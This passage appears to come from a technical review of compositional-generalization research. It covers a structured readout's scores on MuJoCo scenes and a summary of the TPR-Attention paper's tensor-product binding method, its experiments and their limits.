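The structured readout did poorly on scenes from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, scoring 0.452 when given the meaning of each label and 0.569 when it had to infer the meanings. It recognised added stripes almost perfectly but often failed on changes of hue and inverted colours. A looser scoring rule, which allowed two types of edit to share one output, would have raised the 0.569 to 0.790 and hidden much of the failure.

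*TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* addresses binding with an older idea, the tensor product representation. It represents each object as a table with one row per role, such as colour or shape, and each row holds a vector for the value that fills the role. Replacing the colour row doesn't change the shape row. Adding the tables of several objects together in memory would not preserve which colour goes with which shape, so the method multiplies each table by itself before adding it. A query for "yellow" can then retrieve the yellow object's shape.

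The experiments used Montero and colleagues' composition task, in which a model gives one object a property of another. Training left out certain combinations, such as red squares. On these combinations, one layer of the new attention had a lower error than a small residual network or one layer of ordinary attention, and this remained true when two factors interacted.

These interactions were much simpler than those in images, however. The researchers created them by adding a size to a position or by linearly mixing the codes for shape and colour. They also supplied the factors by hand, so the model never had to extract them from an image. The results show that the operation can recombine factors that are already separate, but not whether it would work with a learned encoder or in a network of many layers.
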